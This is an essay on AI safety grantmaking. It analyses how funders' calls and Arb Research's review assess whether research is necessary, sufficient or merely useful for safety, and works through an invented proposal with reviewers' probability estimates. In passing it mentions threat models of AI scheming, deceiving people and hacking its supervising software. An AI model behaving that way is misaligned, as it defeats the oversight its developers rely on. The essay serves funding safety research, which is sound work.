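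One of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a nonprofit developing "Scientist AI". One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. UK AISI writes that the project "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems". If "essential" means necessary, nobody can align a superintelligence without this groundwork. But AISI's reason is that such designs could make future systems easier to supervise and less prone to manipulate people, which supports only the claim that the work would be useful. The quote comes from an announcement, and the reviewers may have seen better arguments.

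The description of another award is more careful, and a funder can learn more from it than from the word "essential" because it includes a condition for the work to improve safety. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method designed to make its results follow a known probability distribution. Predictable training improves safety only if developers can use it to steer toward aligned systems, and the project will examine whether they can.

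### Coefficient Giving's call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research from the large grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving. Two scenarios shaped the request. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities do much of the world's knowledge work. In the other, AI has gone far beyond human level. Open Philanthropy warns that many techniques for human-level agents will probably stop working on superintelligence, because they assume that a system can't completely outsmart people and doesn't pursue distant goals.

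This comes close to naming the worlds in which a technique is useful. But initial applications were only 300 words, and under the call, applicants "may" have to connect their proposal to these situations. The call also gives no probabilities for the situations.

The call's guide to 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), is more demanding about "moonshots", entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. Applicants have to explain why their agenda "would meaningfully reduce risk if it goes well". For example, they should show how it would mitigate or avoid scheming "if all the research bets pay off". This is a good question about p1, the chance of safety with a solution. It also allows for a bypass, since an agenda may avoid scheming instead of solving it. Applicants don't have to estimate p0, the chance of safety without a solution, or the chance that all the bets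 succeed.

For some areas, the guide also defines what would count as a solution. For example, a method for making a model forget dangerous information succeeds only if an attacker with full access to the model's weights can't recover that information. With a test like that, a funder can at least find out later whether the researchers solved the problem they described.

Grantmakers inside Coefficient Giving do a fuller analysis. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for people who want to train with the technical safety team, mentions write-ups that assess possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, along with interviews of outside experts. In the notation used earlier, importance is roughly Δ, tractability is the project's chance of success r, and neglectedness is the chance 1 − s that nobody else finds the solution. The project's value is the product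 of the three, Δr(1 − s).

A grantmaker using these headings may still confuse the three claims and rate a problem as extremely important just because a solution seems necessary. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of AI safety initiatives, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". If nobody owns a problem, s is probably low, but "critical" is as ambiguous as "essential".

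### A review that records assumptions

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most complete record of such claims. It catalogues research agendas, but each entry received only about two hours of work. An entry can include a theory of change, a "target case", the standard alignment problems that the agenda addresses, and published critiques.

The entry on unlearning, for instance, gives "pessimistic" as the target case. Its theory of change is that developers can erase dangerous knowledge, such as virology or the details of a model's own safety controls, more cheaply than they can retrain the model. The entry lists three standard problems, one of which is that a superintelligence could hack the software supervising it. A reader can use the problems missing from the list to work out part of what else must go right. The entry also estimates that 10 to 50 people work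 on unlearning full time, which helps in estimating s.

"Iterative alignment" is the usual practice of training a model and then nudging its outputs in a better direction. Arb Research's entry on it lists about ten assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that no optimizer with its own goals forms inside the model, and that it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice. If the approach needs all ten and they are independent, each has to be about 93% likely for there to be a 50% chance that all of them hold. Arb Research doesn't give probabilities or indicate which assumptions could fail without ruining the approach.

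| | How would a solution reduce risk? | In which worlds? | What else must go right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project guidance | "Pathways for impact", with a theory of change after shortlisting | Not asked | Adoption, in part |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Asked directly of moonshots | Two situations, without probabilities | Some limits of current techniques |
| Arb Research's review | Theory of change | Target case, without probabilities | Assumptions in some entries, plus critiques |

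None of these application forms has a field for bypasses, which are ways AI might turn out safe even if the research failed. An applicant could answer every question well without considering them.

### How far do researchers agree?

Asking many researchers which problems matter most probably won't settle these questions for a funder, because published priorities suggest that the answers would conflict. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its list favors areas its evaluators know and isn't meant as an objective ranking. The Alignment Project deliberately concentrated on areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* regrets that the 2025 call put "so little emphasis" on building systems that do what their developers intend. The commenter considers only one main area directly relevant to that goal and doesn't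 expect much from the moonshots.

These examples show that informed people disagree, but not how many of them do. To be useful to a funder, a survey would also have to ask for more than a rating. Suppose two researchers both rate a subproblem 9 out of 10. One puts the chance of safety at 0.3 with a solution and 0 without one, and the other puts it at 0.9 and 0.6. Both expect a gain of 0.3, so their ratings match. But they disagree about whether a bypass exists and how dangerous AI is, and would probably disagree about many other grants. Asking each researcher for both probabilities, p1 and p0, would reveal this.

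### An invented proposal

In this invented example, four researchers ask for £1 million over two years to work on "goal stability", a way to keep an AI system's goals the same while it continues to learn. They write that solving goal stability "is essential for safe superintelligence".

The funder first asks what outcome they mean. They answer that humans should keep control over AI until 2050, whether or not anybody builds a superintelligence. Their sentence could then mean any of the following:

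- If developers use a solution in time, humans will keep control. (The solution is sufficient.)
- If developers don't use a solution in time, humans will lose control. (The solution is necessary.)
- If the leading AI systems keep learning after release and have acceptable goals to begin with, a solution makes it more likely that humans keep control. (The solution is useful in some worlds.)

The funder estimates that the grant would add 2 percentage points to the chance that someone solves the subproblem and developers use the solution, after allowing for other teams and for developers who ignore the method. It could spend the same £1 million elsewhere and raise the chance of keeping control by 0.2 percentage points. The project is therefore worth funding if Δ is at least 0.1 (0.2 ÷ 2). The table shows what the project would be worth if each version of the claim were true.

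| Version | What the funder has to estimate | Gain from a solution (Δ) | Value of the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Safety without it: 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 point | Fund |
| Necessary | Safety with it: 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 points | Depends on everything else |
| Useful in some worlds | Probability of those worlds: 0.15 to 0.4; gain there: 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.045 to 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.32 points | Depends mostly on the worlds |

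A hurried reviewer might take "essential" to mean both necessary and sufficient. Δ would then be 1 and the project would be worth 2 points, over 20 times the lowest figure in the table. So the funder needs to know which version of the claim the applicants are defending before anyone argues about probabilities.

### Trying to defeat each version

A funder can refute the claim that solving a subproblem is sufficient for safety by finding one credible way a disaster could happen even with the solution. Suppose the solution is a method that perfectly preserves a system's goals, and a company applies it to a system whose goals are slightly wrong. That system could still cause a disaster. The method may even do harm, since later training might have corrected the goals.

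Two reviewers, Kim and Osei, find this story plausible, and each estimates the chance of keeping control. Kim gives 0.7 with a solution and 0.5 without one, while Osei gives 0.85 and 0.8. Kim's gain of 0.2 is enough to fund the project, but Osei's gain of 0.05 isn't. The funder should do the subtraction separately for each reviewer. Subtracting Osei's 0.8 from Kim's 0.7 would suggest that a solution lowers the chance of keeping control, which neither reviewer believes.

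To refute the necessity claim, the funder can look for a way humans could keep control of AI without solving the subproblem. Developers could stop each system from learning after training and repeat all their safety tests before releasing a new version. They might lose customers, but this could work. It is also possible that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2050. Kim gives humans a 50% chance of keeping control without a solution and Osei gives them 80%, so both have in effect already rejected the necessity claim.

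Refuting a strict claim doesn't settle whether to fund the project. If the chance of safety is 30% with a solution, a bypass that works 2% of the time refutes strict necessity, but solving the subproblem still raises the chance of safety by 28 percentage points. If the bypass works 25% of the time, the gain is only 5 points, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

Neither of these objections refutes the claim about some worlds. But those worlds may be improbable, so the funder asks the reviewers to estimate each part of the claim separately.

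| | Kim | Osei |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems keep learning after release | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| If so, their goals are acceptable to begin with | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain from a solution in those worlds | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total gain | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Value of the project | 0.24 points | 0.12 points |

Osei thinks more highly of the method than Kim does, but would still reject the project. If they exchanged their figures for systems that keep learning, Osei would value the project at 0.32 points and fund it, while Kim would value it at 0.09 points and reject it. Exchanging their estimates of the gain would change neither decision. Their decisions differ because they disagree about how companies will build AI.

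Kim's estimates are also inconsistent. The earlier ones implied a gain of 0.2, but these imply 0.12. One of the estimates may be wrong, or Kim may have been thinking of other worlds where the method helps. In the second case, the applicants should name those worlds.

It may be worth paying to resolve the disagreement. If Kim and Osei are equally likely to be right, the project is worth 0.18 points on average, just below the funder's bar of 0.2. Open Philanthropy expected to consider "planning grants" of three or six months for moonshots, mainly so that applicants could develop a proposal and discuss it with advisers. Suppose a £50,000 planning grant would establish who is right. Half the time, the funder would find that the project is worth 0.04 points more than the alternative, so the average benefit is 0.02 points. The £50,000 would otherwise have bought 0.01 points, so the grant is worth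 making if it has a better than even chance of settling the question.

### Are such numbers too uncertain for conceptual work?

Some of these estimates are little better than guesses. The least certain is the 2-point increase in the chance of a solution, which for early conceptual work could easily be 0.1 points or 5. With Kim's gain of 0.12, the project would then be worth between 0.012 and 0.6 points, a range that includes both an obvious rejection and an excellent grant.

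Conceptual research can also change the list of worlds and paths people can consider. People can't assign a probability to a kind of world that no one has described, so a funder who insists on estimates may favor projects that fit existing categories. Someone looking for a robust bottleneck may not yet know which plan the work will help.

Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research and moonshots, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from "off-target" ones. If evaluators can't judge the work, asking them for a probability won't help much. The guide instead emphasizes applicants' records in difficult fields, their engagement with earlier work, and chances to test ideas against the real world.

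I think this objection succeeds against ranking conceptual proposals by their final scores. <br>

A 50-fold range is too wide for a fine comparison, so a funder in that position does better to judge the people and spend small amounts on getting more information.

The estimates are still useful for finding contradictions, which takes much less precision. A chance of keeping control without a solution rules out strict necessity whether it is 10% or 60%. Kim's two estimates of the gain conflict no matter how likely the project is to succeed. The chance of success also matters less when a funder compares similar projects. If two conceptual proposals are equally likely to succeed, the one with twice the gain is worth twice as much, even if nobody knows what that likelihood is.

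Grantmakers already use rough probabilities for other decisions. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose most of their value or revenue within two years, a crash that could also shrink the fortunes that pay for safety research. One commenter reports an estimate of 10% from Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. Another comment suggests that a crash may not matter much, because funding might be worth far less in that world. If that is right, whether the probability is 10% or somewhat higher hardly affects what funders should do.

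According to another comment Chen collected, AI systems are now superhuman at forecasting and could estimate the odds of a crash. They could also help Kim and Osei by forecasting whether leading systems will keep learning after release, which can be checked later. Forecasts of how much a solution would help are harder to trust, because nobody can score them afterwards.

Applicants also have an incentive to exaggerate if high estimates win grants. A funder can reduce this problem by having independent reviewers estimate the probabilities. Applicants would instead describe the most plausible disaster that could happen despite their solution, the best way they know to bypass the subproblem, and the circumstances in which their work would matter most. Reviewers can check those answers for omissions, such as a missing bypass, which probably means the applicant didn't look very hard for one.
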